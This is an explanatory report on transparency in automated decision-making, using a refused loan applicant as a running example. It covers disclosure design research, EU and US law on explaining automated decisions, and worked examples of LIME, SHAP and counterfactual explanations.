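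But many cards lack such statements. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. Roughly 60% listed unsuitable uses, and only about 20% covered interpretability, the topic closest to functional transparency. An earlier analysis of many more cards, summarised in *MetaGAI* (2026), found that sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. These figures may not apply to lending, because developers who upload free models have different duties from a bank, but they show that developers don't always complete a standard template.

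Even complete cards may give readers too little information about the tests behind the results. *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) points out that none of the established disclosure formats makes the evaluation procedure a main subject. For example, a bank could truthfully report that its model's predictions were correct for 95% of borrowers. If it had tested the model only on people it had lent to, readers could learn little from that figure about how many of the people it refused would have repaid.

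Longer documents aren't necessarily more informative either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which assesses how much AI companies disclose, found that disclosures had become wordier, partly because the companies now wrote most of the reports themselves. Meanwhile, some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to share. OpenAI, for instance, named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but disclosed nothing about its provider in 2025.

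### Which descriptions help laypeople

If documents for developers don't suit the public, a provider has to decide what a short description for laypeople should contain. *Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions* (Saxon, Levy and colleagues, 2021) examines this question using 55 summaries of language software, all from research conferences. The summaries describe tools the public might use, such as translators, news aggregators and language-learning games.

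Four doctoral students rated how well each summary explained the system's task (what it does), its function (its components and how they work) and its data (its inputs, its outputs and what the developers collect). Ten online workers then read each summary, reported how well they understood the system, and answered questions about phrases they had just read.

Readers reported a better understanding of the task when the summary explained the task well (a correlation of 0.49). They also reported a better understanding of how the system worked (0.40), although an explanation of the task doesn't contain that information. A good explanation of the function had no statistically significant correlation with either kind of reported understanding.

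Saxon and colleagues describe an illusory link between explaining a system's task and understanding how the system works. A reader can learn why translating French into Arabic is difficult without learning how the translation software works. Similarly, an applicant who reads that the bank's model "estimates whether you can comfortably repay" may think she knows how it works when she has learned only its purpose.

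Readers of summaries written in plain, less academic language also reported better understanding, but they did not recall the text better. As in Rader and colleagues' News Feed experiment, people can feel better informed without having learned how the system works.

The evidence is correlational, and researchers wrote these summaries for other researchers. The four raters also agreed less about function than about task. Such disagreement weakens correlations, though probably not enough to hide one as large as 0.4. With 55 summaries, the study could easily have missed a small benefit from explaining the function.

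A provider could reasonably start by explaining what a system does, because people can hardly follow an account of how it works before they know that. People who feel they understand the system may still need more explanation. Asking them to predict the algorithm's decisions, as Cheng and colleagues did, would be a better check of their understanding.

### Revealing detail in stages

With progressive disclosure, a system shows a short description first and gives more detail each time the user asks, up to a full description. Designers of early word processors used it to hide advanced controls from beginners. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) ran further experiments with the E-meter, their tool for rating the mood of a text, and then proposed using the technique for explanations.

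In one experiment, 74 people tried both the plain gauge and the version that coloured each word. Beforehand, they expected the coloured version to be slightly more accurate. After using both, 37 people preferred the plain gauge and 37 preferred the coloured version. Thirteen complained that the colours were distracting, though scores on a standard questionnaire showed no difference in mental workload.

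Some people preferred the plain gauge because they misunderstood it. Of those who chose it, 24% said it took the context of their writing into account, but both versions ran the same model, which only added up the weights of individual words. The colours made this limitation visible, and without them users imagined a more capable system.

Detail also caused misunderstandings. In interviews with twelve students, several were puzzled that the E-meter treated the word "I" as slightly negative. Psychological research links frequent use of "I" to low mood, so the model had learned a real pattern, but it looked like a mistake to the students. Others expected the overall rating to match the proportion of green words. They didn't realise that one strongly negative word could outweigh several mildly positive ones.

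One student pressed the button that revealed the colours and then tried to press it again. The student wanted "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does". In response, Springer and Whittaker proposed, but did not test, a design that explains the E-meter in stages. The E-meter would first show only its rating. One press would add a sentence about how it weighs words, a second would show the few words that mattered most, and later presses would reveal the remaining words and then information about the training data and the model.

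*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which 32 people read about the training data of a tool that recommends property. The explanation was either a summary or a detailed account, shown either all at once or in stages. People who received the details in stages wrote the best critiques of the tool, with about the same mental workload as people who read summaries. Details presented all at once did not consistently produce better critiques than a summary. Participants nevertheless tended to prefer the summaries. The results are promising but tentative, because each group had only about eight people.

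The main danger of progressive disclosure is that many people will stop at the first stage. If that stage hides the system's errors, as the plain gauge did, they will overestimate the system. The first stage therefore has to include whatever people need in order to notice a problem and object.

For the loan applicant, the first screen could show the decision, the age, income and balance the bank used, and buttons to correct a mistake or request a review. The second could show how the three facts combine into a score and what the threshold is. A third could show how uncertain the prediction is and how many past borrowers resembled her, and a fourth could offer the model card and her raw data. She can see that her recorded balance is a year out of date without going past the first screen.

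### Explanations that few people will find

Putting information behind a button can also hide it. *Behind the Feed* recorded 210 transparency cues in the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn. A cue was any part of the interface that disclosed, explained or let users act on a decision about recommendations, advertisements or content moderation.

Only 18% of the cues appeared where the user saw the result of the decision. Another 49% were in a menu or information panel, typically two taps away. A further 24% were on settings pages, typically four taps away, and the remaining 9% were in policy documents, about five taps away. The study's term for this is "compliance by displacement", meaning that a platform can technically provide an explanation but put it where it has little practical use.

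The cues also differed in what they let users do:

| Type of decision | Cues | Visible where the result appears | Offers a history, log or public archive | Offers a way to contest the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and ranking | 114 | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Advertising | 67 | 36% | 25% | 0% |
| Moderation and integrity | 29 | 14% | 14% | 31% |
| All | 210 | 18% | 14% | 5% |

Most cues (82%) helped users make some sense of a decision, but few let them check the explanation or challenge the result. Platforms did worst on recommendations, which affect users every time they open the app. When users could act, such as by choosing to see less of something, the app seldom showed how long the choice would last or what else it would affect.

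The counts apply only to the versions studied, because platforms change their interfaces often and vary them between users. The study did not measure how many people find each cue or check whether the explanations are true. It also can't show that a platform made anything hard to find on purpose, since a phone screen has little room and many users may not want an explanation beside every post. Still, a regulator could easily count the taps.

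Progressive disclosure gives users useful information at the point of decision and lets them tap for more detail. A "Why you're seeing this" menu item is acceptable if the post already shows a short reason. If the menu holds the only explanation, most users will probably never see it.

### Overload, secrecy and gaming

Critics have long objected that disclosure overwhelms people. Norval et al. and Mei et al. both acknowledge that too much information can make a system harder to understand. An organisation that has to release its records can even exploit this by releasing so many that nobody finds the important ones.

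This objection applies strongly to sending people everything at once but only weakly to sending them information in stages. It also gives regulators a reason to judge disclosures by what recipients can do with them. For example, a bank could show its refusal notice to 50 people and count how many find the balance the bank used, a test that ten thousand pages would fail.

Companies also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets to competitors and help people game their systems. Mei and colleagues add that attackers can use information about how a system works. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) note in *Transparent to whom?* that even Reddit, which they count among the most transparent companies of its kind, keeps parts of its code closed to prevent abuse.

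A bank can give a loan applicant much of what she needs, including her own record, the decision and the way to appeal, without telling competitors anything about its model. Publishing the full lending rule would reveal something to them. The bank could instead publish the main factors and whether each one helps or hurts an application, and let a regulator or an auditor examine the rest in confidence. The applicant would then have less functional transparency and would have to trust someone else's inspection.

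Whether people can game a published rule depends on the rule. Suppose the bank announces that it lends to anyone with a balance of at least $14,000. An applicant who saves another $10,000 to qualify has become a safer borrower, and the bank should welcome that. If she instead borrows the $10,000 from her brother for a week, she meets the rule but is no more likely to repay. The bank could prevent this by using her average balance over six months. Keeping the rule secret would also make the trick harder, but it would keep honest applicants from learning that they should save.

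### Seeing a system and changing it

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) question the assumption that people who can see inside a system can therefore understand it and hold it to account. One of the ten limitations of transparency they describe is that it can be disconnected from power. Exposure changes an organisation's behaviour only if the organisation is vulnerable to it. Their example is data brokers, whose industry has so far withstood calls for openness.

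Another limitation of transparency that Ananny and Crawford identify is the burden it places on individuals, who have to seek out the information, interpret it and work out why it matters. They would rather hold systems to account by examining the people and institutions around an algorithm as well as its code.

They are right that understanding a decision does not change it. The 32-year-old applicant can understand a rule that penalises her age and still not get a loan. She needs someone who can overrule the decision, another bank to go to, or an organisation that will take up her case. Only 5% of the social media cues offered any way to contest a decision, which fits the objection.

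But this is an argument for supplementing disclosure, and Norval and colleagues accept that transparency alone doesn't produce accountability. People can hardly challenge a decision if they don't know what it was or which facts it was based on. *Does Transparency Improve Governance?*, a review of 16 studies on government, found that transparency programmes were more likely to succeed when citizens could easily understand the information, cared about it and were given a clear course of action. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) similarly defines transparency as meaningful only if it connects to people's lives and supports the possibility of action.

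Recipients can also act together. Kemper and Kolkman argue that algorithms can't be held to account without a critical audience, meaning people with the interest and ability to scrutinise them. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe one that formed among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers could not easily share information about the people who hired them, so researchers created Turkopticon, which made bad employers visible. Workers used it to push collectively for better jobs.

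Loan applicants could do something similar. One person's record can't show whether the bank treats groups differently, however clearly the bank presents it. A consumer organisation with the records of 500 applicants could compare refusal rates among people with similar incomes and balances. It would need the raw files, with their keys and timestamps, as well as the readable version.

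## What the law requires people to be told

A refused loan applicant has a legal right to some of the information she needs. EU law lets her ask how an automated procedure turned her data into a decision. US law entitles her to the main reasons for the refusal, though a lender can state a reason in as few as two words. Neither EU nor US law requires the lender to tell her how uncertain its prediction about her was.

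### Meaningful information about the logic

Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds on them. If it makes automated decisions about them, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. The organisation normally has a month to answer a request. Articles 13 and 14 also require it to give the information about automated decisions without being asked, when it obtains the data. Regulators can fine an organisation that violates these rights up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

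Article 12 requires the answer to be concise, intelligible, easily accessible and in plain language. The files full of database keys that Norval and colleagues received would probably not meet these requirements.

The right to learn about the logic behind a decision is certain only when software makes the decision without human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The GDPR gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application. If a loan officer weighs the software's score against other evidence before deciding, the bank can argue that it has no duty to explain the logic.

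Companies that only calculate scores used to argue, similarly, that someone else made the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that a score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract.

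### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading case on what people must be told is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated rating, had found that she could not be relied on to pay.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain its logic. The company replied that the logic was a trade secret. It had given her only her score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data received "equal weighting". The score indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

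In October 2019, an Austrian court found that the company had broken the law. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, declined to do so, and CK went to court again. The second court appointed an expert, who concluded that she needed at least:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth and address
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company had given her for each factor
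- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check its account. With all this information, she would have had something close to functional transparency in Creel's sense, provided she could follow the formula.

The Court of Justice did not adopt the list. It held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain the result. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used, however complex the calculation. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court reasoned that people can't properly use their right to contest automated decisions if they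 don't understand the reasons for them.

The Court's scepticism about formulas fits the results of Cheng and colleagues, whose participants struggled with a simple admissions formula even when they could see all of it. But a consumer organisation acting for CK might find a formula very useful even if she can't use it herself, and the ruling does little to help such organisations.

The words "actually applied" are valuable because they rule out a general account of how credit scoring works. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment of CK differed from the one it sent her, she can demand the real one and an explanation of how the company reached it.

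### How much of the rule must a company reveal?

The Court suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how much a change in her data would have altered the result. Such an explanation would resemble the bank's advice to the 32-year-old loan applicant to raise her balance to $14,000.

That advice was correct whether or not a higher income would also have earned her the loan. The ruling leaves national courts to decide whether a single counterfactual is enough. If it is, the bank can comply without revealing which rule it uses. If the bank must instead vary each of the three facts in turn, the applicant will also learn of any income threshold. The second requirement seems better, since a person who doesn't know that her income mattered can't contest the income figure the bank used. The bank could also state where its advice holds, which is the idea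 behind the explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose.

A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the applicant may see. The Court therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

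This stops companies from deciding alone what they can keep secret, but it is slow, and few people would litigate for years over a €10 phone contract. More than five years passed between the first Austrian judgment and the ruling in Luxembourg, which only settled how the court in Vienna should interpret the law.

### The AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including most software that assesses people's creditworthiness. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. If the bank bought its lending software, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

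Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use. These must state how accurate the system is, by what measures, and which known circumstances could affect its accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also cover how well it performs for particular groups and how to interpret its output. A bank might learn from the instructions that the software predicts poorly for people under 25, but the provider doesn't have to give the instructions to applicants.

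Under Article 86, someone seriously harmed by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This includes decisions that a person makes based on the software's output, which the GDPR right may not cover. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An explanation of the system's role may reveal little about how the model works. For example, "The software scored your application and an officer confirmed the refusal" describes the role accurately without mentioning age, income or balance.

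Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, amended the Act. The Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Mondaq, a legal commentary site, lists credit assessment among the uses with the 2027 date.

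Article 13 clearly doesn't apply yet, but Article 86's status is less clear. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the Act's timetable, postpones the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 13 is in one of those sections, but Article 86 is in a later chapter, so the general date of 2 August 2026 seems to cover it. But Article 86 concerns only high-risk systems, and the provision that classes credit software as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A bank can therefore argue that its credit software isn't legally high-risk until December 2027. That argument looks strong, so applicants may be unable to rely on Article 86 before then.

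The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were to apply through national law from 20 November 2026, may help her sooner. When a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, the consumer can request human intervention, a clear explanation of the assessment (including the "logic and risks involved") and a review of the decision. The consumer has this right even if the software did not make the decision alone.

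### Reasons for refusal in the United States

US lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before machine learning became common in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, require a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to request them. These duties are the same whether a person or a computer made the decision.

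The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender can't just state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. But under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The bank could therefore tell the applicant only "account balance". She would probably guess that her balance was too low, but not that another $10,000 would have been enough.

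The commentary also describes two acceptable ways for a lender with a scoring system to select the principal reasons. Both find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One uses the average of applicants who just passed, and the other uses the average of all applicants. The choice can change the answer, as in this invented example where an applicant needs 100 points:

| Points | Age | Income | Balance | Total |
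|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 30 | 35 | 20 | 85 |
| Average of those who just passed | 33 | 30 | 38 | 101 |
| Average of all applicants | 35 | 60 | 36 | 131 |

Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, she is 18 points behind on balance and 5 ahead on income, so her balance is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 25 points behind on income and 16 behind on balance, so her income is the main reason. Both answers comply with the regulation. The first is probably more useful to her because it compares her with people who narrowly got a loan.

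A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a separate notice when a decision relies on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) notes in *Circular 2023-03* (2023) that this duty also applies to employers, landlords and insurers. The notice names the agency that supplied the report and tells the person how to get a free copy and dispute errors. An applicant has no right to this notice if the bank used only its own records and the application form.

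### What happened to the two circulars

The CFPB is the federal agency that interprets these lending rules. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons, even if the model is too opaque to provide them. Its 2023 circular added that lenders can use the checklist of reasons on the CFPB's sample forms only if the ticked reasons are specific and were the principal ones. For example, if a model marked someone down for shopping at certain stores, the lender couldn't tick "insufficient income" just because it was the closest item on the list.

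The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025. Its website now marks the 2023 circular as archived, which doesn't by itself show whether the agency formally withdrew it.

The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from ECOA and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. A lender that can't extract reasons from its model still breaks the law if it refuses someone without giving any. But applicants have lost a plain official statement to cite, and lenders may reasonably expect the agency to pursue the issue less. Applicants can also sue under ECOA for their actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages in an individual case.

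### A state law with an exception for banks

Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, in force since 31 July 2025, gives people more than the federal lending rules do. When a company uses automated profiling for an important decision about people, they can question the result and learn the reason for it. Where feasible, the company must also tell them what they could have done to get a different decision and what they could do in future. They can review the data the company used and, if the data were wrong, have the data corrected and the decision reconsidered.

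This is almost exactly what the loan applicant wants to know. However, the Act exempts banks and credit unions, as well as data covered by the main federal law on financial privacy. She could use it against many other companies, but not against the bank that refused her.

### Predictive tools in health records

US rules on medical software have required disclosure to professionals rather than patients. ONC (2024), the federal office responsible for health information technology, issued the HTI-1 rule on certified electronic health records. Since January 2025, the rule has required software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to make 31 "source attributes" available to its users. These cover who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, its known risks and limits, the data it was trained on, how well it performs, and how its developer will monitor it (Nonalgorithmic, *Who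 is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026).

This amounts to a compulsory model card. It describes the tool's general performance to a hospital, but not how uncertain the tool's output is for a particular patient.

The requirement will end when ONC's new rule, HTI-5, takes effect. ONC published the rule on 28 October 2026, and the GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives its effective date as 28 December 2026. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), the rule also removes developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The $1.55 billion in the title is the estimated saving from the whole rule, which removes 14 of 60 certification criteria and revises seven, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost.

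One of ONC's reasons for the removal was that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some said the cards' actual readers were the hospital teams that buy software and check its safety. Both claims could be right, because a clinician treating a patient has little time to study training data, while a purchasing committee may take weeks to choose a tool. Low use at the bedside is a good reason to stop displaying the cards there, but a weak reason to stop requiring developers to write them. From 28 December, a hospital that wants the information will have to ask for it in its contract.

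Nonalgorithmic contrasts this with a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%, which means reviewers approved about 58% of the requests the AI had not. The AI was not necessarily wrong in all of these cases, since a system may be designed to pass doubtful ones to people. The public learned of the gap only because the government kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain them. A description of the tool written before launch could not have included these figures.

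### What the refused applicant could demand

Suppose the bank's software refuses the 32-year-old without human involvement in December 2026. Her rights depend on where she lives:

| Law | What she could get | What she might still not learn |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | The age, income and balance the bank recorded, and how it used them to reach the refusal | The full formula, or other changes that would have led to a loan |
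| Consumer Credit Directive (EU, through national law) | An explanation of the assessment and a review by a person | How the bank treats other applicants |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Probably nothing before December 2027 | How the model works as a whole |
| ECOA (US) | The principal reasons, such as "account balance" | The balance the bank recorded, the threshold, and how far short she fell |
| Minnesota's privacy law | Nothing from a bank | Everything beyond what federal law provides |

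The difference matters most if the bank's record of her balance is a year out of date. In the EU, she can see the recorded figure, notice the error and have the bank correct it. In the US, the words "account balance" might make her suspect an error, but ECOA doesn't require the bank to show her the figure.

A 19-year-old applicant may also get a less certain prediction, because the bank has hardly any experience with people her age. None of these laws expressly requires a lender to tell an applicant how uncertain its prediction about her is. Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest, but it covers the system's accuracy overall or for a group, and the information goes to the bank. The Consumer Credit Directive's reference to "risks" might cover the general possibility of error, but it doesn't mention an estimate for the individual.

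The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling might indirectly help a loan applicant. Suppose a bank trains several models and refers an application to a loan officer whenever the models disagree strongly. The referral is part of the procedure the bank actually applies, so a complete explanation should mention it. If the bank never measures its uncertainty, it has no such step to explain.

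## Explaining a single prediction after it is made

A bank can explain a refusal to an applicant without describing its whole decision function. It can apply a separate method to the finished model to account for her prediction alone, and the result is called a post-hoc explanation. The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, such as the bank's advice to raise her balance. LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods, which give each feature a number for its share in the prediction.

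### Why providers explain one case

A simple model hardly needs a separate explanation because, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the model itself is the best one. A bank that adds up points for age, income and balance can publish the points, but it would have nothing comparable to publish if it used a large neural network or averaged the predictions of hundreds of decision trees.

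Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, give five reasons why explanations that single out a few features have become popular. Most of these are benefits to the provider. Firms can make their models as complex as they like. They can also keep the models secret, which makes them harder to game. The explanations give the recipient a concrete justification or instruction, software can produce them automatically, and they appear to satisfy the law in both the United States and Europe.

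The recipient of a decision may want a local explanation because she is asking about her own case. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argue that she may want to understand the decision, contest it or get a different one next time, and that she can do all this without knowing the model's internal logic. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, similarly suggest that users care more about what a system does than about how its developers built it. They add that providers must clearly label local approximations, which can look just like descriptions of how the model actually works.

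The three methods are easier to compare on one invented case. Suppose the bank's model gives the 32-year-old applicant a refusal score of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the bank lends only at 0.3 or below. Her balance of $4,000 and income of $50,000 both count as low, and her age does not affect the score.

### LIME: a simple formula for the neighbourhood

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). The method relies on a complicated function often looking simple close up, much as a short stretch of a winding road is nearly straight. LIME requires the applicant's record and the ability to run the model on other records, but not access to the model's internals, so it works with any model.

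For data in a table, the usual software proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Divide each feature into ranges. The default is four, each containing a quarter of the training data, according to *Explaining the Explainer* (2020).
2. Create artificial applicants by choosing a range at random for each feature, and then a value within that range. A typical number is 5,000.
3. Run the model on every artificial applicant.
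4. Give more weight to those who resemble the real applicant.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few features to the model's scores.

The fitted formula uses a simplified record z′ for each artificial applicant z. It contains a 1 for every feature in the same range as the real applicant's and a 0 for every other feature. LIME chooses the formula g that solves

ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ],

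where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² and πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

L adds up the squared differences between the model's scores and the formula's. The weight πₓ shrinks as the distance D from the real applicant grows, at a rate set by σ. Ω penalises complicated formulas, in practice by capping the number of features so that a person can read the result.

In the loan example, there are four kinds of artificial applicant. Assume that everyone of the same kind gets the same score, and that the weights of the four kinds add up to the totals shown here:

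| Balance | Income | Total weight | Model's refusal score | LIME's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 4 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| Low | Not low | 2 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Not low | Low | 2 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| Not low | Not low | 1 | 0.2 | 0.07 |

The best-fitting formula starts at 0.07, adds 0.50 for a low balance and adds 0.30 for a low income. The applicant would see two bars, one for each addition. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows the same kind of output for house prices, with a green or red bar for each range.

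The formula fits best where the weight is greatest, but it isn't exact even there. In this model, a low balance and a low income together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, and a simple sum can't reproduce that. The bars also depend on the weights, and would have been 0.45 and 0.25 if all four kinds had counted equally. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) points out that choosing ranges at random produces a sample that resembles the whole population more than a neighbourhood, so only the weighting in step 4 makes the explanation local.

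### SHAP: sharing out the score

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share, called her Shapley value, is a weighted average of how much the profit rises when she joins each possible group of her colleagues. In SHAP, the features correspond to the employees and the prediction to the profit.

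Let v(S) be the model's output when it has only the features in the set S. With n features in a set N, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The weights make φᵢ the average rise over all the orders in which the features could become known.

A model can't normally run with a blank in the record, so the bank has to decide what to put there. Suppose it fills in a typical borrower's figures, $14,000 for a missing balance and $60,000 for a missing income. The refusal score is then 0.2 with neither of the applicant's features known, 0.5 with her low balance alone, 0.3 with her low income alone, and 0.9 with both. Two features can become known in two orders:

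| Order | Rise from low balance | Rise from low income |
|---|---|---|
| Balance, then income | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Income, then balance | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The two values add up to 0.7, which is the rise from 0.2 to 0.9. But the low balance alone adds 0.3, and the low income alone adds 0.1. The remaining 0.3 is an interaction, an effect that appears only when both are low. SHAP gives half of it to each feature, so someone who sees only 0.45 and 0.25 can't tell that it exists.

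This can matter a great deal to the applicant, because two banks can give her the same accurate explanation even though acting on it would get her a loan at only one of them. Suppose another bank's model has no interaction, and its four scores are 0.2, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.9. Its SHAP values for her would also be 0.45 and 0.25. If she raises her balance to $14,000, her score at the first bank falls to 0.3 and she gets the loan. At the other bank it falls only to 0.45, which is still above the limit.

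Lundberg and Lee's main argument for SHAP is a uniqueness proof. They consider explanations that add up a contribution from each feature, and require three properties:

- Local accuracy: the contributions, plus a starting value, add up to the model's actual output.
- Missingness: a feature that is missing from the record gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its share doesn't fall.

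Only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME's usual weights violate local accuracy, and the 0.87 in the earlier table is an example. Lundberg and Lee also found weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values. These weights force the formula to be exact when all the features are known and when none are.

The proof applies only after someone has decided what a missing feature means, so it is less decisive than it sounds. The computation is also difficult because the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature. Fifteen features have 32,768 combinations, and 50 have more than a quadrillion. Software therefore samples the combinations or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

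### Leaving a feature out

Chen, Covert and colleagues describe three main ways to fill in a missing feature. If the bank knows the applicant's balance and leaves out her income, it can do any of the following:

| Method | What replaces her income |
|---|---|
| Baseline | One fixed figure, such as $60,000 |
| Marginal | The incomes of all past applicants, with the model's scores averaged |
| Conditional | The incomes of past applicants who also had about $4,000, with the scores averaged |

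The marginal and conditional methods give the same answer if the features are independent. Incomes and balances usually aren't independent, and the conditional method can then credit a feature that the model never uses.

For example, suppose a bank's model uses only applicants' balances. It gives a refusal score of 0.8 to the half with low balances and 0.2 to the rest, so the average is 0.5. Suppose also that 80% of applicants with low incomes have low balances. For an applicant with a low balance and a low income, the marginal method attributes 0.3 to her balance and nothing to her income. With the conditional method, knowing only that her income is low raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.68, because she probably has a low balance. The method therefore attributes 0.09 to her income and 0.21 to her balance, even though a pay rise alone would not change her score.

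Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested the two methods on a model of loan defaults trained on records from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them in that order with their average values, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed because their model was a weighted sum on the scale they measured. In such a model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how far the prediction falls when that feature is set to its average.

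They conclude that the choice depends on the purpose, which seems right. An applicant wants to know what this model responds to, so the marginal method suits her better. A regulator may want to know whether a model that omits race still depends on it through other features, and the conditional method can help reveal that.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues on causal grounds that the marginal method is correct, although Lundberg and Lee had presented it as an approximation to the conditional method. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the choice between the two a catch-22. The conditional method requires another model of how the features are related, while the marginal method runs the bank's model on unrealistic people, such as a 19-year-old with a surgeon's income, for whom its scores may mean little.

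The choice could soon affect the reasons refused borrowers are given. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a US bank's proposal to use baseline Shapley values to pick the reasons in its refusal notices. In the loan example, the notice would list "account balance" before "income" but would not mention that the two were much worse together.

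### Counterfactual explanations: the nearest acceptance

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations to help people act on a decision. Such an explanation describes changes to a person's record that would have led to a different decision. Ideally, the changed record is as close as possible to the real one.

Finding such a record is like training in reverse. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights. The search for a counterfactual holds the weights fixed and adjusts the data. For an applicant x and a target score y′, it looks for the record x′ that solves

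argmin over x′, max over λ, of [ λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ].

The first term is a penalty for missing the target, and the second is the distance from the real record. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance as

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, meaning the median distance of people's values from the median value. Dividing by it puts years and dollars on a common scale. Adding up absolute differences, and not squared ones, favours changes to only a few features, which are easier to read.

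The procedure for the loan applicant would be:

1. Set the target y′ to 0.3, the highest refusal score at which the bank lends.
2. Start from a random record and adjust it until the total is as low as possible for a small λ.
3. Increase λ and search again, until the score is close enough to the target.
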